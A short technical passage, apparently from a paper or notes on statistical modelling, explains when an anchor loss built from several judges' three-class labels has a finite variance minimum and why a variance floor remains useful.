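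Anchor labels from several people would address the cause. In the first worked example, the ten judgements give the anchor loss a finite minimum at σ = 1.30. But the solution is finite and positive only if the judges use all three classes. If nobody puts the response below −1, q₁ is 1 and the best σ is zero, even if the judges split evenly between middle and top. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, four judges would use all three classes only about 21% of the time, so the network would have to combine judgements of many similar responses. A flexible network may fit each response separately instead. A variance floor is therefore still useful, and the thresholds define its unit.
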